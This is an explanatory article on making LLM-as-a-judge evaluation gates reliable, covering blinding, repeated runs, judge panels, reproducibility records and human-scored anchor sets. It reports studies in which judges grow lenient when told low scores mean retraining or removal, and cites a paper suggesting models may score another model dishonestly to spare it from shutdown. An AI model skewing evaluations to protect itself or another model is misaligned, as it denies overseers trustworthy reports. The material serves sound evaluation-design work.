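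The gate's logic should be in a separate program, which compares the judge's score with the cut-off and decides what happens next. The judge's prompt then doesn't need to mention a pass mark, retraining or release. The rubric can still reveal the cut-off if it describes a 4 as "good enough to ship", so the descriptions of score levels should be about the work.

The team should then check whether the judge can still identify the source. In a call separate from the scoring, the team can show the judge two outputs for the same task and ask which one the judge's own model wrote (or, after a few labelled examples, which came from the current version). Random guessing would be right about half the time, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points over 200 pairs, so 60% accuracy would be good evidence that something still identifies the source.

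### A notice about the stakes

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a judge is told how its scores will affect the model it is judging. They fixed 1,520 responses before judging began: 600 each for HarmBench and WildGuard, two collections of harmful requests, and 320 for MT-Bench, a set of general questions. A quarter of the responses were safe answers, a quarter were refusals and a quarter were overtly harmful. The rest were borderline or flawed, such as an explanation of how household chemicals react that leaves out the safety warnings.

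The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning. Each labelled every response safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline prompt was only "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three each added a short notice. One said that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently removed from service, and the third that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

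The largest drop on the two safety collections was for DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of borderline HarmBench responses as unsafe under the baseline and 23.3% under the deployment notice. A filter that discards flagged responses would then let through about 77 in every 100 instead of 67. Most of the other changes were much smaller. The table shows the change in the share flagged as unsafe, in percentage points, averaged over the three judges and four kinds of response.

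| Notice | HarmBench | WildGuard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −3.2 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| Permanent removal | −2.0 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Deployment | −2.8 | +0.4 | −1.2 |

These averages come from the full results of Gupta and colleagues. Their summary reports larger average falls, from −2.2 to −3.5 for each combination of judge and notice, but the full results give −0.3 to −2.6. A fall can also be an improvement. Qwen wrongly flagged 10% of the safe HarmBench answers under the baseline and 7.3% under each notice. The judges seem to have become less severe, which helps on safe answers and hurts on harmful ones.

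Gupta and colleagues base their claim that the bias is consistent on 72 comparisons on the safety collections. They report that 58 showed either leniency or no change, which would be very unlikely if each had an even chance of doing so. Their tables contain only 56 such comparisons, and ten of those showed exactly no change. Six of the ten are Qwen's verdicts on refusals, where the baseline rate was already 0% and could not fall. Of the 62 comparisons that did change, 46 moved toward leniency and 16 toward strictness.

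Those 62 results aren't independent, because each baseline is used in three comparisons. If a baseline run came out a little strict by chance, all three notices would look lenient. DeepSeek-V3, for example, flagged one HarmBench refusal out of 150 under the baseline and none under the notices, so that one response counts as three cases of leniency. Averaging the three notices for each baseline leaves 24 results, of which 17 are lenient, 5 are strict and 2 show no change. If these results were independent, chance would produce a split at least this lopsided toward leniency a little under 1% of the time, so some leniency is probably real. But nearly all of it is on HarmBench, where the split is 11 to 0, compared with 6 to 5 on WildGuard. The count leaves out MT-Bench, where the results are mixed. Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 were more lenient toward flawed answers there but stricter toward refusals.

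It is less clear that the stakes caused the leniency. Gupta and colleagues predicted that the threat of permanent removal would have the strongest effect and that the deployment notice would make judges stricter. Instead, removal had less effect than retraining, and deployment also produced leniency on HarmBench. A judge inclined to help the candidate would be lenient in all three cases, because a high score gets a model deployed. But a judge that reacts to any added paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" would be too, and the experiment has no irrelevant notice of similar length to tell the two apart. Changes in wording also changed verdicts in Zhu's and Guo's experiments. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark run on 25 judges, found that rephrasing a request produced more disagreement than repeating it on all four of its tasks. A stronger version of Gupta's experiment would include a neutral notice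 and a second baseline run.

Gupta and colleagues also conclude that the judge's reasoning doesn't reveal the bias. A keyword search found no acknowledgement of the notices in any of the 4,560 judgments DeepSeek-R1 made under them. But a search for words such as "retrain" and "decommission" would miss a paraphrase like "this audit matters". Finding no matches at all is also suspicious, because the list included "production" and "consequence", which ought to occur somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful requests even if the judge ignored the notice. Perhaps the search didn't cover the full reasoning.

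All three judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and no replication on newer ones seems to have appeared by December 2026. A 2026 paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, suggests that newer models may score another model dishonestly when a low score means shutting it down. Leaving the stakes out of the prompt makes sense even while these questions are unresolved, because a language model can score the work without knowing the stakes and omitting them has no downside.

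### Earlier scores

The evidence for hiding earlier scores is stronger. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. One set of prompts contained only the task, the text and the rubric. A second set added that the text was a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and a previous score. The previous score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

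With the full note, seven of the eight judges scored the same texts lower. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points, while the scores of the two larger Llama models hardly changed. Calling the text a revision without giving a previous score generally had less effect. In a closer look at a few models, most of the shift came from the presence of the note, and the exact previous score mattered little within the failing range.

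In a loop that retries failed outputs, such a note makes the judge stricter on the second attempt than on the first. With GPT-4.1's average shift, a draft that would score 4.2 without the note would get about 3.8 as a revision and fail. Telling the judge to disregard the note did not reduce the shift in the case that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, and neither did asking it to reason step by step, so deleting the note is safer than warning the judge about it. Their tests used only failing scores, so they don't show whether a record of high scores would help a version already in use.

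### Names, labels and style

Hiding names does less than it seems it should. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, without names and in random order. A model may rank its own answer first simply because it is the best, so the researchers compared the ranks that different judges gave to the same answer. If $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, the self-preference of model $j$ is

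$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

or the average rank from the seven outside judges minus the rank from the model itself. A positive value means that the model places its own answer closer to first than the others do.

On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than outside judges did. The difference was positive for all eight models, ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30% of its competitors, but that was still 0.73 places higher than the outside judges ranked it. Judges also favoured the two answers from their own model family by 1.27 places, though that figure includes their own answers.

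Ansari and colleagues then repeated 200 of the questions with the names showing. The average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding the names did not reduce self-preference in this test, even though the blinded prompt also told judges not to infer who had written what.

Some of this preference may be unrelated to authorship. A model that misunderstands a question tends to write a wrong answer and then approve of it, and it might approve of the same mistake from anyone else. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. The paper attributes almost 90% of the self-preference it examined to judges' difficulty assessing the answers. Ansari and colleagues did not use such a control, and their comparison with physicians'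 rankings is unfinished, so nobody yet knows how often the outside judges were the ones in error.

For a gate, though, the cause hardly matters, because the judge still scores candidates built on its own model family more leniently than the rest. When a team replaces a GPT judge with a Claude judge, candidates based on GPT may lose an advantage and those based on Claude may gain one, even though the candidates themselves haven't changed.

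Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections of story elements instead of written text. Ten models each chose 20 elements from a list of 200, repeated this 30 times, and then rated all the models' selections on 7-point scales. When the selections weren't labeled with their source, the judges on average did not favor their own once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. That result excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. With them included, the judges favored their own selections by 0.18 points.

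The judges then rated selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". They gave scores 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, whether or not the label was true. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. In a smaller test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale and novelty ratings by slightly more, but lowered feasibility ratings.

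The label "your own" had a large effect on scores, but real names didn't increase self-preference for Ansari and colleagues. One possible reason is that a model may not know which product name is its own, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. The tasks also differed, with one set of judges ranking eight answers side by side and the other scoring one selection at a time. A prompt that asks a model to grade "your previous draft" contains the same kind of label that changed scores, which a team can avoid by starting a fresh call and presenting the draft as an anonymous text.

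Even with names and labels removed, a judge may favour answers that share its own habits of vocabulary, layout, length and argument, without identifying which model wrote them. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to disguise these habits in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, giving reasons, and then judged pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. When a judge's own answer was wrong, the judge was more likely to prefer it if it also recognised the answer as its own (a correlation of 0.63).

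Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognize the answer as its own and less likely to prefer it. Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite its competitor's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. This increased the judge's preference for its own wrong answer, apparently because it chose the answer it agreed with once the styles matched.

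Opinions and choices can identify a model too. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, a simple classifier given only the story elements picked the right model out of ten 50.7% of the time. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when the judge scored against a rubric, and it was stronger for outputs that the judge recognised. Disguising outputs more heavily is therefore a poor remedy, and it may also change the quality of the work. It is simpler to choose a judge from a model family with no candidates in the pool.

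### People who know the entry score

Human judges can also react to a cut-off, and some of the best evidence comes from trials of antidepressants. These trials usually admit only patients whose score on a depression scale reaches a minimum. The clinic staff who score patients know the minimum and want to fill the trial's places. As a result, patients enter with scores that are too high, which researchers call *baseline inflation*, and then seem to improve when the scoring returns to normal.

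*Comparing Baseline MADRS Distributions by Inclusionary Scale Use in Major Depression Studies* (Kott, zu Eulenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,034 first scores from 20 trials. All the scores were on the MADRS, a 60-point depression scale, but 14 trials used it to decide who could enter and 6 used a different scale. First scores were 2.6 points higher in the trials that used the MADRS to decide entry, after adjustment for how strict each trial's minimum entry score was. The trials weren't randomly assigned to a scale and may have differed in other ways. Four of the six researchers work for Signant Health, a company that sells services to clinical trials.

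*Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial* (Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues, 2010) reports a more direct comparison. At three points in the trial, a rater at the clinic and a remote rater on video each interviewed every patient, and neither saw the other's scores. Only the clinic's score counted for entry, and it had to be above 17. Of the patients who passed, 35% got a score below 17 from the remote rater. Patients on placebo then improved by 7.5 points according to the clinics but only 3.2 according to the remote raters.

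Some of that gap would appear even with honest raters, because selection on a noisy score favours overrated patients just as it favours overrated prompt edits. Chance doesn't as easily explain why the clinics' scores were still higher a week later, or why the difference had disappeared by the end of the trial, when nothing depended on a high score. Kobak worked for a company that supplied remote raters.

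Raters' scores may also depend on whether they know when the gate applies. Some trials start by giving every patient a placebo, and remove those who improve before the real comparison begins. Worldwide Clinical Trials (2021), a company that runs trials, cites a comparison of three such studies. In two, the raters knew when the placebo period would end, and fewer than 10% of patients counted as improved. In the third, the raters didn't know, and about 28% of patients counted as improved. The company advises hiding the minimum score from both patients and staff.

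Inflation isn't universal. In *Independent and Site-based Ratings of Symptom Severity in Pharmacogenetics Clinical Trials*, Negash, Dechairo and colleagues (2022) found signs of high first scores at some clinics, but most of those clinics didn't have scores bunched around the cutoff for entering the trial. They concluded that bias toward admitting patients "was not evident".

Remote raters seem to reduce inflation at entry, at least in Kobak's trial, but they have not reliably made trials better at telling a drug from a placebo. Khan, Faucett and Brown (2014), in *Magnitude of change with antidepressants and placebo in antidepressant clinical trials*, describe a trial in which remote raters decided who was eligible and didn't know what stage a patient had reached, and patients had a different rater at every visit. Escitalopram, an approved antidepressant, still did no better than placebo.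 In another trial, the clinics' ratings showed a significant benefit (p = 0.030) and the remote ratings did not (p = 0.124). Removing one bias doesn't guarantee that a rater measures well, but neither result proves that blinding did harm, since trials of effective drugs fail for many reasons and those two p-values are not far apart.

People who filter training data can work like the remote raters. They score each item against the rubric, and a program applies a cut-off they haven't seen. Hiding the cut-off also removes the temptation to raise a score that falls just short of it, as examiners can be tempted to do.

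### What blinding costs

Some context is part of the task, so the judge needs it. Judging a medical answer requires knowing whether a doctor or a patient asked the question, and judging an agent's work requires knowing which tools the agent had. If the rubric covers whether a revision dealt with a complaint, the judge needs the complaint but not the score that came with it. A useful test is whether a fact should change a careful expert's score. If it should, the rubric should specify how, and the judge should receive that fact for every candidate.

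Kapetanovic and colleagues point to research in which seeing earlier scores helped human raters calibrate when individual ratings were noisy. This only helps if the earlier scores are informative, and they also pass on any drift they contain. Hiding the consequences from human reviewers may also make them read less carefully, if they think nothing depends on their scores. A team can tell reviewers that the work matters without telling them where the cut-off lies or which result would save a model.

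Style is harder to separate from quality. If the rubric covers tone or clarity, the judge has to see wording that may reveal which model wrote the response. Rewriting the response to hide the model completely would also remove part of what the judge is supposed to score.

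## Scoring again: repeated runs, panels and independent scorers

Even with a fixed rubric and a blinded prompt, a judge may give the same answer a 7 one time and an 8 the next. The obvious response is to score the answer again. People who say they have reproduced a score may mean any of three things. They may have run the same judge again on the same input, which measures its noise. They may have given the input to several judges, which shows how much the score depends on the choice of judge. Or an independent team may have repeated the scoring from stored inputs, which tests whether the records and software produce the reported score.

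### Running the same judge again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, make the same comparisons 50 times. There were 29 tasks, including writing, coding and maths problems, each with one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from the larger GPT-4o. On every run, the judge named the better response or called a tie. In separate runs, it scored each response on its own from 1 to 10. Both judges ran at the default temperature of 1. (Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each token, which is a word or part of a word.)

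The flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict. If $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{tie}$ count the three verdicts over $N$ runs, it is

$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{tie})}{N}$$

The flip rate averaged 13.6% and was almost the same for both judges, but it varied widely between questions. In 25 of the 58 combinations of judge and question, all 50 runs gave the same verdict. In 16, more than a fifth of the runs departed from the most common verdict. The highest flip rate was 56%, which is possible because a tie counts as a third verdict. This was a hard test, since the judges gave both sets of responses average scores above 9. Candidates that differ more in quality should produce fewer flips. Both judges are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

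The study also reports a position bias. GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict was "A", which the paper describes as the response shown first, on 21 of the 29 questions (72%, p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini's was "A" on 17, which could easily be chance. However, the paper also says that the order was random on every run, and response A always came from GPT-4o-mini, so a steady preference for A looks more like a preference for that response than for a position. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference may explain part of the result.

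A majority vote over several runs removes much of the noise. If each run independently gives the minority verdict with probability $p$, a majority of three gives it with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If a single run has probability $p = 0.136$ of returning the judge's less common verdict, a majority vote of three runs returns it about 5% of the time, and a majority of five 2% of the time. Repeated runs help less on a question near an even split. With $p = 0.44$, three runs lower the probability only to 41%, and eleven runs to 34%.

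The 5% figure is too low for Yagubyan's data, because the flips are concentrated on close questions. Applying the formula to each question's own flip rate and then averaging gives about 10%. This matches the result of Yagubyan's simulation, in which the majority verdict of three runs differed from the 50-run verdict about 10% of the time, and reducing that to 5% took 11 runs.

Averaging does the same for scores. A judge's scores for a single response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Suppose a response has a long-run average of 7.3 and the cut-off is 7. If the noise is normal, a single run would fail it about 31% of the time, and the average of four runs about 16%. But more runs reduce only the noise, not the judge's severity.

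Every candidate should get the same number of runs, or at least be subject to the same rule for adding runs. Re-scoring only the candidates that narrowly fail, and accepting any pass, makes the gate more lenient, just as retries do.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

In Yagubyan's test, repeated runs at temperature zero differed, although they should be identical because the model always picks the most probable token. Over ten runs, the average flip rate was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

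Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this kind of variation to changes in the size of the batch, the group of user requests that a server processes together. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The batch size affects the order of the additions and changes with the number of other users, so the model may compute slightly different probabilities for the same prompt. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

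To see how often this happens, the lab sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

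A fixed seed (the starting number for a random-number generator) doesn't solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random sampling of tokens, not the rounding. A team that runs an open model on its own machines can choose software that controls both. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one such option and reports that two separate training runs using it produced identical curves. A team that rents a hosted judge usually can't control how the provider batches requests.

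*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these numerical differences are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A judge's close verdicts should therefore be the most likely to change.

Perfect repeatability can hide how close a decision was. A judge that prefers A in 51% of runs at temperature 1 may choose A every time at temperature zero, and the log would then look the same as if A were the clear winner. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, had each judge score every essay three times at temperature 0.7, partly to measure the variation between runs.

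### Panels of different judges

A panel gives the same input to several judges and averages their scores or takes a vote. Some pipelines keep a training example only if enough judges agree on it. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. For $k$ judges, the variance of the mean error is

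$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

Only the part with $k$ in the denominator shrinks as the panel grows. With $r = 0.6$, five judges still leave 68% of one judge's error variance, and no number of judges can bring it below 60%. If the errors were uncorrelated, five judges would leave 20%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Its main panel had ten judges, from five small open models with two prompts each. Another panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people.

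| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Share of one judge's error variance left | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small open judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 29% | 3.5 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 46% | 2.2 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 71% | 1.4 |

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't ensure that they are independent. On one dataset, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different model families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

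Agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. The human majority may have been debatable in some of these cases, but independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

The same problem affects comparisons between two checkpoints. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but those votes are not all independent. Hossain and colleagues drew many such sets from one category of questions. A test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, while a test that treated each pair as one observation found one in 52%.

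Low correlation is no reason to choose weak judges, though. On 400 pairs that both of Hossain's panels judged, the majority vote of the ten small judges was right 60% of the time (counting ties as wrong), compared with 93% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. A panel can also do worse than its best member. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. However, a team needs reference labels to know which judge is best.

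A panel of different models protects against drift better than repeated runs of one model. If one of five equally weighted judges becomes 0.33 SD more lenient, the panel's average score rises by only 0.066 SD. A team that logs each judge's scores separately can also see that that judge has moved away from the other four. But if a new kind of candidate misleads all five judges in the same way, the average shifts by the full amount and the judges still agree with each other.

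### Requiring every run to agree

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, combined repeated runs with two other changes. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as a factual error, flattery or a missed sign of distress. Analysts review the responses that the judges flag. Most flags were false alarms. A second judge re-examined 140,000 flagged failures from a six-month period and did not confirm 94% of them.

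MagicSchool now flags a response only if every run of the judge fails it, with up to five runs depending on the kind of failure. It also chose a judge model for each kind of failure and made the rubrics less strict. The old flattery rubric, for example, could fail a response for three phrases of praise in a short span. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching.

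On a fixed set of 2,482 synthetic cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the real failures among them rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that are real failures, rose from 0.6% to 49%. The new judges also caught all 570 cases designed to be unmistakable failures.

The panels account for only part of the improvement. For three of the judges, flags fell by about 40% on average when the team went from one run to three with the same rubric. Five of the 21 judges still use a single run, so all of their improvement came from the rubric and the choice of model. Based on the team's logs, the rubric edits appear to be the main cause of the gain in precision, but Rohlfs and colleagues did not test every combination of changes.

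The two precision figures aren't fully comparable either, because the team checked the 4,002 old flags partly with fixed rules and the 88 new ones by hand. That difference can't explain much of the improvement, since the old precision would have been only 1.1% even if all 43 real failures had been among the old flags. A bigger concern is that the team chose its settings using the same 2,482 cases, so precision may be lower on new cases. The unmistakable failures are also little help in estimating how many borderline failures the judges now miss.

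Flagging a response only when every run fails it reduces noise, but it also makes the check more lenient. If a judge fails a borderline response in 70% of runs, this rule flags it 70% of the time with one run, 34% with three and 17% with five. That suited MagicSchool, whose analysts were losing time to false alarms, but Rohlfs and colleagues warn against the rule for front-line moderation. It would also let more harmful examples through a filter on training data. Changing the number of runs under this rule changes the standard, even if the judge and rubric stay the same.

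### Repeating the scoring from stored inputs

An independent team can repeat the scoring only if the original team kept enough records. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between re-scoring stored outputs and generating new ones. Re-scoring keeps the candidate's text fixed, so any change in the result must come from the scoring. In eight cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of 72 settings from the documentation alone.

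| What to store | Why |
|---|---|
| The judge's exact model identifier and the time of each call | The provider may put a new model behind the same name |
| The full prompt as sent, with the rubric, system message and order of candidates | Software may shorten or rearrange the text |
| Temperature, token limit, stop sequences and any seed | A different limit can cut off the verdict |
| The candidate's raw output and the judge's raw reply | Another team can read the reply differently without calling either model again |
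| The parser (the code that extracts the verdict) and its rule for unreadable replies | The same reply can produce different scores |

A small change in settings can move a score by about 80 percentage points. One benchmark limited GPT-5.4's answers to five tokens, below the provider's minimum of 16, so every request failed. The scoring software extracted stray letters from the error messages as answers, which gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. On another benchmark, the same stored outputs from the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole answer had to match exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

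Those mistakes concern the candidates' answers, but code that reads a judge's verdict can fail in the same way. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) documents its parser fully. Twelve judges rated answers from 0 to 1, and the software took the first number in each reply, cut anything above 1 down to 1, and recorded 0.5 if it found no number. A reply of "8 out of 10" would therefore be recorded as a perfect score. The judges also saw only the first 300 characters of each answer, a limit that can't be inferred from the rubric. The original runs didn't count parser failures, but a later run with identical results did.

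Seeds are worth storing, but many providers don't offer them, so *LLM Judges as Raters* kept every request and reply word for word.

With these records, the second team can first run the parser on the stored replies. If the scores don't match the originals exactly, the fault is in the software or the records. The team can then send the stored prompts to the judge again. Differences within the judge's usual noise are expected, but larger ones suggest that the model has changed or the records are incomplete.

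### Consistent judges can still be wrong

A judge that always gives the same verdict may be repeating a mistake. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in about 541,000 judgments. For 16 of the judges, they repeated each comparison three to five times at temperature zero, with the two responses in both orders. They turned off caching because saved replies would make any judge look perfectly consistent.

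Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the share of comparisons won by the first-listed response was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.988 and a position bias, measured the same way, of 12.5 points. Norman and colleagues call this a paradox and explain that a judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly consistent. More runs in the same order would only repeat the bias, whereas running both orders and combining the results would largely cancel it.

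Only these two of the 16 judges had both a consistency above 0.95 and a bias above 10 points. GPT-4o-mini's position bias was under 5 points in these tests, which is another reason to doubt that position explains the 72% in Yagubyan's study. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks, so the results show fixed biases and don't measure drift.

Repeating runs doesn't resolve disagreements between judges either. In Yagubyan's study, the two judges still reached different verdicts on 7 of the 29 questions after 50 runs each, so replacing one judge with the other would change those seven verdicts.

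MagicSchool had a much larger shift of this kind when a provider upgraded the model behind its factual-accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team spent considerable time establishing that the responses had not become worse. Running the upgraded judge five times on every response and averaging the pass rates would still have given about 11%. Re-scoring the previous day's stored responses would have been more useful, because their quality could not have changed.

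## Detecting drift with a fixed set of human-scored items

To check for drift before a pass rate collapses, a team can set aside items that people have already scored, called an *anchor set*, and have the current judge score them at regular intervals. The items and their human scores never change, so if the judge's scores move by more than noise would explain, the judge has changed. Examination boards similarly have markers re-mark old scripts.

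If $\bar{x}_t$ is the judge's average score on the anchors at time $t$, and $s_t$ is its severity as before, then

$$\bar{x}_t - \bar{x}_0 = -(s_t - s_0) + \text{noise}$$

The human-scored anchor items stay the same, so a change in the judge's scores for them can't come from a change in their quality. When a team instead compares this month's candidates with last month's, a falling pass rate could mean either a stricter judge or weaker candidates.

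Noise limits how small a change the check can detect. Yagubyan measured noise of about 0.6 points on a 10-point scale. With that much noise, the averages from two passes over 200 anchors would typically differ by about 0.06 points even if the judge had not changed, so a difference of 0.2 points would be good evidence of drift.

This comparison doesn't use the human scores. The team uses them to check whether the change was an improvement. Suppose a judge used to score the anchors 0.4 points higher than people did, on average, and now scores them 0.1 points higher. The gate needs a new cut-off, but the judge has moved closer to the intended standard.

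A judge can change even if its average score stays the same. Li had two Gemini models score about 1,500 chatbot responses from 0 to 4. Their average scores for correctness differed by 0.03 points, yet 30% of the responses got a different score. Some of that must be noise, since each model scored each response once. Zhang and Yang describe a worse case. When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge, it gave 93% of research proposals the same score as one another. The team should therefore also check whether the judge's scores for the anchors are as spread out as before and rank them in the same order.

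### Choosing the anchors

The anchors should come from the same kind of work as the candidates, because a judge can change on one kind of work and not on another. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a human-scored set that Netflix built for a judge of short texts explaining why the service recommends a title. The set held about 900 explanations from three sources. Some came from the system that normally writes them, Netflix's writing experts wrote others to contain known faults, and a language model generated borderline cases, which people then rated. Netflix used the set to tune and test its judge and kept adding to it, so it wasn't a frozen anchor set, but the same three sources would suit one.

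About 54% of Netflix's examples were failures, although failures are much rarer in the system's real output. A random sample would have contained too few to measure how often the judge catches them. In its October 2026 guidance on auditing judges, Google warns that a lenient judge can look accurate if most of the test items are good, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). If 95 of 100 anchors deserve to pass, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time and catches no failures. Google recommends statistics that correct for chance agreement, such as kappa, which would be zero for this judge. It also recommends scoring the same output several times and comparing at least two judge models.

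It helps to include extra anchors with human scores near the cut-off. A small shift in the judge changes the verdict only on items that were already close, so these anchors give the best estimate of how many decisions will change. But using only borderline items would be risky. If every anchor had a human score near 7, a new judge that gave everything a 7 would appear to agree with people almost perfectly. A team with 200 anchors and a cut-off of 7 out of 10 might choose half with human scores from 6 to 8 and spread the rest over the whole scale. No study here tests that split, so it is only a starting point.

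Some evidence that extreme items are uninformative comes from a study of a different kind of anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) examined leaderboards that compare every model with one reference model, the anchor. It tested each of 22 models as the reference on 750 prompts. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on about 500 prompts, which therefore reveal little about how the others rank. An average pair of models got different results against o3 on 45% of the prompts, compared with 61% against the mid-ranked o3 Mini. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 also matched human preferences worst, with a rank correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the best reference. An essay that every judge gives full marks is uninformative for much the same reason, since a more lenient judge can't score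 it higher.

People should score the anchors without seeing a model's scores. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes a controlled study in which an AI model's suggestions shifted crowdworkers' labels toward its own answers, and the model then appeared more accurate when tested against those labels. If the current judge's scores influenced the human scores on the anchors, that judge would look unbiased and any replacement would look worse than it was.

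The team must also keep the anchors out of everything it uses to improve the judge. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends refining the judge's prompt on one set of human-scored examples and then testing it on new inputs. A prompt tuned on the anchors may match their human scores closely and still be too lenient on other inputs. Pasting an anchor into the prompt as a worked example is worse, because the judge can then copy the score. A private set of anchors is safer than a public dataset, because the next version of the judge may have been trained on the public dataset's human scores.

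### Refreshing the set

An anchor set eventually goes out of date. After a change of policy, the old human scores still reflect the old rule, so a judge that still applies that rule will pass every check. The candidates may also improve until most of them are better than any anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the best reference model is one of similar ability to the models under comparison, so the reference has to change as those models improve. The anchors probably have to change too.

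Refreshing the anchors can erase the record of drift. Suppose a judge becomes 0.02 points more lenient every quarter, too little to notice. If the team replaces the whole set each quarter and treats the current judge's scores as the new baseline, the judge will be 0.16 points more lenient after two years and no check will have detected it. It is better to replace perhaps 25% of the anchors at a time and keep comparing the rest with their original baseline. The team can also compare the judge's scores with human scores on the new anchors, provided the human scorers have kept to the same standard.

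To avoid stale items, Netflix had people rate about 300 new explanations a week during its online tests, with at least three raters for each. The majority label was the reference for scoring both the judge and each rater. An alert went off if the judge's score fell more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. For example, if three raters catch 86%, 90% and 94% of the bad explanations, the standard deviation is 4 points and the judge must catch at least 82%. In weeks with harder explanations, the raters disagree more, so the allowed gap is larger.

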